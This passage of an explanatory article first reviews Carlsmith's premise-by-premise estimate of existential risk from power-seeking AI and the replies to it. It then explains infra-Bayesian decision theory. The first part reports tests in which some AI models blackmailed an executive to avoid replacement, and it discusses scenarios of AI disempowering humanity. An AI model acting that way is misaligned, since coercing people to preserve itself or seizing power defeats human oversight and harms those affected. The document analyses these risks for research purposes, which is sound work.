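| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
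| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. He called the estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

Changing one or two premises changes the total substantially. Raising the probability of alignment difficulty (premise 3) from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%, and also raising human disempowerment (premise 5) from 40% to 80% brings it to 20.6%. Lowering only alignment difficulty to 10% gives 1.3%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, his totals ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. The list of premises is therefore more informative than the 5% total, because it lets two people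 see where they disagree.

Much of the report is about why people might fail to prevent the problem. Developers could try to give systems the right objectives, but they had no reliable solution to either outer or inner alignment. They could build narrow systems or systems that care only about the short term, but general systems that plan far ahead are more useful. They could restrict where a system operates, but a more capable system has more ways around the restrictions. Carlsmith still put the probability that alignment would be difficult at only 40%, partly because strong selection against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and partly because he expected testing to expose many faults before deployment. He also expected smaller incidents to prompt corrections before any trillion-dollar failure.

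### Soares's objection and Shah's estimate

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objected to both the numbers and the method. A person who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step of an argument a probability of around one half, so six steps produce about 1/64, or 1.6%, and three steps produce 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares feared that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected this effect. He also argued that the later probabilities should be close to 100%, because if the early steps come true, some underlying cause probably makes the rest likely too.

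A long list of required conditions can make survival look unlikely just as easily as it can make catastrophe look unlikely. As an illustration, Soares supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the conditions listed are for survival or for catastrophe. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asked how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

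Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need several things to happen. For example, the chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny. He thought his own argument needed at least three steps: advanced AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it. He agreed that any common cause should appear in the premises, but saw little connection between how easy alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. He conceded that trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than his numbers implied.

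Soares's own estimates suggest that the method explains less of the disagreement than he feared. He got 77% from a three-step version of the argument and 69% from the six-step version, so splitting it up lowered his answer by only eight percentage points. Most of the gap comes from the probabilities given to the premises. Soares gave alignment difficulty 90% and disempowerment 95%, and using those two figures alone would raise Carlsmith's total more than fivefold. Carlsmith's three-step version also comes to about 5%, but this is weak support for him because he deliberately kept his estimates consistent.

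The dispute over disempowerment was partly about warning shots, failures serious enough to alarm people but not to end human control. Soares thought few AI systems would be able to do trillion-dollar damage but unable to kill everyone. He didn't expect people to learn from a warning shot anyway, since COVID-19 had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example "fairly compelling" but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which many countries became far more cautious about nuclear power.

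Shah's view was much closer to Carlsmith's. In #170 of the Alignment Newsletter (2021), he called the report "a great investigation" of the usual argument and gave his own estimate of 3%, made without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He raised it to about 4% after deciding that he had put the chance of high-impact failures (premise 4) too low. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny given how uncertain they both were. The agreement is not fully independent, because Shah had commented on earlier stages of the report and used the same six steps. He summarised Soares's comments in the same issue without giving an opinion on them.

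### Evidence and revisions since 2021

The premise about incentives has held up best. Carlsmith gave it 80%, which now looks low because AI companies sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, and compete to build more capable ones. Treating both the capability and incentives premises as certain, and keeping Carlsmith's other figures, gives an overall probability of 9.9%.

Evidence on the difficulty of alignment is mixed. In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that language models understand human values too well to pursue a badly worded goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The exchange is good evidence that the model understood what people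 want, but a model's answer to a question is a poor guide to what it would do as an agent under pressure. In June 2025, Anthropic reported tests in which models from several developers acted as agents inside fictional companies. Some blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had built the scenarios to leave few other options, so the tests show that such behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in normal use. The behaviour was also far less damaging than Carlsmith's later premises require.

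Carlsmith kept the same six premises in a 2025 book chapter. He has also written more about when power-seeking would be rational for an AI system. The system must be able to plan, it must care about consequences far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it, and seeking power must be its best option overall. He covered the first two conditions briefly and spent longer on the third, which he thought people often neglect when they appeal to instrumental convergence. Gallow's billionaire example illustrates the same point, since power can be useful to an agent without being worth what the agent must give up and risk to get it.

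## Infra-Bayesianism: deciding when the world is too large to model

Turner's theorem describes an agent that knows every state of its world and where each action leads. No agent in the real world knows that much, partly because the world contains the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent without that knowledge could still learn and choose well. Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published it as a sequence of forum posts in August 2020, starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

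Shah summarised the theory in Alignment Newsletter #143, on 24 March 2021. He wrote that he finally understood the sequence well enough to summarise it thanks to Daniel Filan's interview with Kosoy two weeks earlier on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research.

### Why a Bayesian agent runs into trouble

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a weight. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and the agent moves weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted what it has observed. If one hypothesis is exactly true, which learning theorists call the realizable case, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge on what actually happens. If none is true, there is no such guarantee unless the environment meets other strong conditions, such as settling into a stable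 statistical pattern.

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts them with AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment but is outside them all and has to be larger than any of them. An embedded agent is smaller than its world. A complete hypothesis about that world would include a complete model of the agent, which is usually more than the agent can hold.

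Kosoy gave Filan two reasons for this. An agent that read a prediction of its own action could do the opposite. The agent also has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. Even AIXI is too complex to be included in its own hypotheses. They describe computable environments, and AIXI has to solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which nothing in a computable environment can do.

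When Shah posted a draft of his summary, Kosoy added that an environment containing other agents of similar complexity is also too large for an agent to model exactly, even if the agent is outside it.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which no probabilities are assigned. In Shah's example, the environment is an infinite sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits come from flips of a possibly biased coin, and the agent knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, and any choice amounts to a prediction. If it treats them as fair coin flips, for instance, it is certain that about half of them will be ones in the long run.

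An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. If the coin lands on one 70% of the time, the set contains every distribution in which the even bits behave like flips of that coin, whatever the odd bits do. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The agent judges each action by its lowest expected utility over the set. A one-dollar bet at even odds that the next even bit is a one has an expected gain of 40 cents under every distribution in the set, so the agent accepts it. The same bet on an odd bit is certain to lose under some of the distributions, so the agent declines it. Appel and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst distribution "Murphy".

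The agent can still learn, because it has many such hypotheses and a prior over them. If hypothesis H_i has weight w_i, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min_{p ∈ H_i} E_p[U | π]

where U is utility and E_p is the average under the distribution p. A hypothesis describes some property of the world, such as "the even bits are all zero", and an agent whose world has this property can discover it and use it without a theory of everything else.

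Shah presented infra-Bayesianism's contribution as a decision procedure that uses Knightian uncertainty and still behaves sensibly. Kosoy thought this gave it too much credit, because economists and decision theorists had already worked with sets of distributions under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy saw the new part as combining these sets with reinforcement learning theory. An agent that learns needs a rule for updating a set of distributions after an observation, and the obvious rules fail.

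### The update and the term b

Shah illustrates the problem with two distributions, A and B, and a piece of evidence E. E has probability 0.5 under A and 0.01 under B. The agent gets utility 1 if E does not occur. If E occurs, the agent must choose between action x, which yields utility 0.4 under A and 1 under B, and action y, which yields 0.5 under A and 0 under B.

| Method | x under A | x under B | Worst for x | y under A | y under B | Worst for y | Choice |
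|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning before E | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 | y |
| After E, ordinary Bayesian update of A and B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | x |
| After E, unnormalised measures only | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | x |
| After E, measures plus b | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.75 | y |

Before the agent sees E, its best plan is to choose y if E occurs. Under A, this plan is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the agent then sees E and updates A and B separately in the ordinary way, it abandons the plan because y now has a worst case of 0. B counts fully after the update, even though E was very unlikely under B.

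A first repair is to multiply each distribution by the probability it gave to E, without rescaling it to total 1, which gives an unnormalised measure, m. Shah suggested reading its numbers as how much the agent cares about each possibility, rather than how likely it is. The agent should now care much less about B than about A, but shrinking B's numbers also makes B more likely to be the worst case, and x still scores higher, 0.01 to 0.

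The second repair is to record, in the term b, what the agent would have received if E had not happened. Here b is 0.5 under A and 0.99 under B, because the utility without E is 1. Adding b back gives worst cases of 0.70 for x and 0.75 for y, the same as before the observation.

An infradistribution is a set of such pairs (m, b). If f gives the utility of each possible history h, its value is

E[f] = min_{(m, b)} [ Σ_h m(h) f(h) + b ]

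When the agent observes E, m(h) becomes 0 for every history in which E fails, and the expected utility of those histories is added to b. The agent then rescales all the pairs together so that a constant utility of 0 has value 0 and a constant utility of 1 has value 1. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, which turns 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.40 and 0.50. These are the utilities of x and y under A alone, so B no longer affects the choice.

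The update is dynamically consistent, meaning that if the agent initially wants to do Y on seeing X, it still wants to do Y after seeing X. This holds in the example because the update moves part of each total from m to b without changing the total, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The introduction to the sequence gives an example in which b matters even though both distributions make the evidence equally likely. A fair coin lands, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". In the COPY environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Suppose the agent would say "tails" after tails, and the coin lands heads. Without b, both answers have a worst case of 0. The value of b is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS,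 and including it raises the worst case to 0.5 for "tails" but only 0.25 for "heads".

To get this consistency, the agent has to calculate b, which requires knowing its utility function and what it would have done in the branches it didn't observe. A Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without knowing either. When there is only one distribution, b adds the same amount to the value of every action and so doesn't affect the agent's choice, which is why ordinary Bayesian updating is a special case.

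### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor offers an agent two boxes, and the agent may take only the first or both. The second box contains $1,000. The first contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Yet agents who take only the first box leave with $1 million, while agents who take both leave with $1,000.

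An infra-Bayesian agent cannot directly express the hypothesis that something in the environment correctly predicts its choice. Instead, it has Knightian uncertainty about the prediction and assigns infinite utility to any outcome where the prediction is wrong.

| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| First box only | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 |

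The worst case for taking one box is $1 million, and the worst case for taking both is $1,000, so the agent takes one. Infinite utility can never be the worst case, so the agent acts as if a wrong prediction were impossible. The agent will never observe evidence against this assumption if the predictor really is reliable. Appel and Kosoy called this the "Nirvana trick". Kosoy later found a less arbitrary version, in which the set of distributions that can follow a wrong prediction is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention.

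A reader of a later explanation asked how this differs from a version of evidential decision theory that gives wrong predictions zero probability. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what it indicates about the world. The two approaches make the same choice in Newcomb's problem but differ in counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy described to Filan. A predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays $1 million if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. The term b preserves this value after the flip. If the predictor expected payment, b is $500,000 and refusing would make the prediction wrong. If it expected refusal, b is 0 and paying would make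 the prediction wrong. The worst case is therefore $499,950 for paying and 0 for refusing.

This matches updateless decision theory, an earlier proposal from the same research community to follow whichever policy looked best in advance. Kosoy said nobody had fully formalised it before infra-Bayesianism.

The theory fails on one variant, in which the agent sees what the million-dollar box contains before it chooses, and the predictor fills that box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes will leave the million-dollar box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so the mistake is never exposed and the infinite utility never applies. More generally, the basic theory can't handle an environment that punishes an agent for what it would do in a situation with probability zero. The problem goes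 away if there is a small chance that the box is full regardless of the prediction. An agent could get the same effect by sometimes acting at random, but Kosoy called this "a little hacky".

### Why the worst case?

In #143, Shah called the theory "significant progress" on embedded agency but found its focus on the worst case odd, because it seemed unnecessary. As far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give all the same results, with suitable changes elsewhere. Human risk aversion, the obvious justification, is quite different from always assuming the worst, and the results didn't seem to depend on risk aversion. He wondered whether many other rules would work, provided they did not average over the distributions in the set.

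Kosoy replied that planning for the worst case provides guarantees. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable, then in the long run the agent gets at least the utility that hypothesis guarantees. Best-case reasoning offers no such guarantee, since an agent that assumes the best outcome in a set may get a much worse one. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that nearly any guarantee a designer might want can take infra-Bayesian form.

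Shah accepted the point about guarantees and asked whether best-case reasoning would still solve Newcomb's problem if wrong predictions had a utility of minus infinity. Kosoy agreed that it would. So Shah was right about the decision problems, but solving them was only part of the theory's purpose. Kosoy's answer about guarantees is convincing for an agent that has to learn.

The guarantee depends on the class of hypotheses being learnable. The 2023 post *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that a class is learnable if a patient enough agent can explore, work out which environment it is in and still lose little overall. An agent may be unable to do this if it can make an irreversible mistake while exploring.

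Another reader objected that people don't plan their lives around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. An infra-Bayesian agent needn't either, because it assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and one of them can cap the probability of a stroke. A hypothesis in which disaster is inevitable also doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it lowers the value of every action equally.

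It therefore matters which uncertainties get probabilities. Shah imagined that another agent chooses the odd bits and seems slightly more likely to choose ones. A cautious bettor might place a small bet on a one, but an agent with Knightian uncertainty about those bits would never bet. One reply was that the agent should also have a hypothesis that the odd bits are partly predictable, so that it bets occasionally and stops if it keeps losing. Shah thought this made sense, but he still wanted to know which facts about the world determine the right set of pairs, and in one comment he suggested maybe leaving the philosophy alone for a while.

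### Regret bounds and a first working agent

Kosoy next applied the theory to naturalized induction, the question of how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that includes it. Standard reinforcement learning treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel, without placing it in a physical world. Kosoy discussed the resulting theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

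Later papers worked out how fast an agent can learn, measured by regret, the difference between what the agent could have earned and what it did earn. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), a master's thesis, Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms". Each arm has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and an adversary chooses from the set in every round. Kosoy gave an algorithm with an upper bound on regret for certain families of hypotheses, and proved lower bounds for some special cases.

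Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, covered a much wider range of problems. If f_M(a) is the worst-case expected reward of action a under hypothesis M, the regret over T rounds is

T · max_a f_M(a) − E[total reward]

for the least favourable environment that fits M. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns, on average, about as much as the most optimistic true hypothesis guarantees, or more. This is a precise form of Kosoy's reply to Shah, and it means that such an agent can exploit an environment that isn't hostile.

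For one standard type of reinforcement learning problem, their bound grows with √T, where T now counts episodes, while the previous best bound grows with T^(2/3). With a thousand times as many episodes, the new bound grows about 32-fold and the old one 100-fold. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they left open whether any efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T. This is a serious gap because the theory is meant for agents with limited computing power.

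In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) presented the first working infra-Bayesian agent. They built it for small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world. With a single pair (m, b), it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

They also tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a fallible predictor. The agent took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is optimal. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the team gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty.

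In the most informative test, agents chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether its world was safe or risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
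|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent. A regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The agent's regret was this high because its designers had given no probabilities to "safe" and "risky". With a prior over the two, it would have behaved like a Bayesian agent here, so the result depends on the choice that Shah had asked about. Aryal and colleagues acknowledged that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, unlike the regret in Appel and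 Kosoy's bounds, and that scaling to large problems remains an open problem.

### A theory that few people can assess

The mathematics has kept most alignment researchers from judging the programme. Appel and Kosoy warned at the start that readers would have to take in "a tower of novel concepts" and couldn't finish the sequence in one sitting. In January 2021, the alignment researcher adamShimi wrote a guide to the posts because they were "really dense" and hard to understand fully. Shah, who read alignment research every week, admitted in #143 that he didn't yet understand the theory that well. In his comments under #149, he was considering covering such topics more briefly.

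A LessWrong user later asked one of the field's founders for an opinion on the theory, saying it had received little discussion because very few people could evaluate Kosoy's claims directly. In March 2023, someone offered $500 for an explanation in game-theoretic terms. The original introduction now has a note that its notation is obsolete and that newcomers should read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* by Brittany Gelb instead. Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, from May 2025, begins with the problem of the missing true hypothesis and explains it without using measures and pairs.
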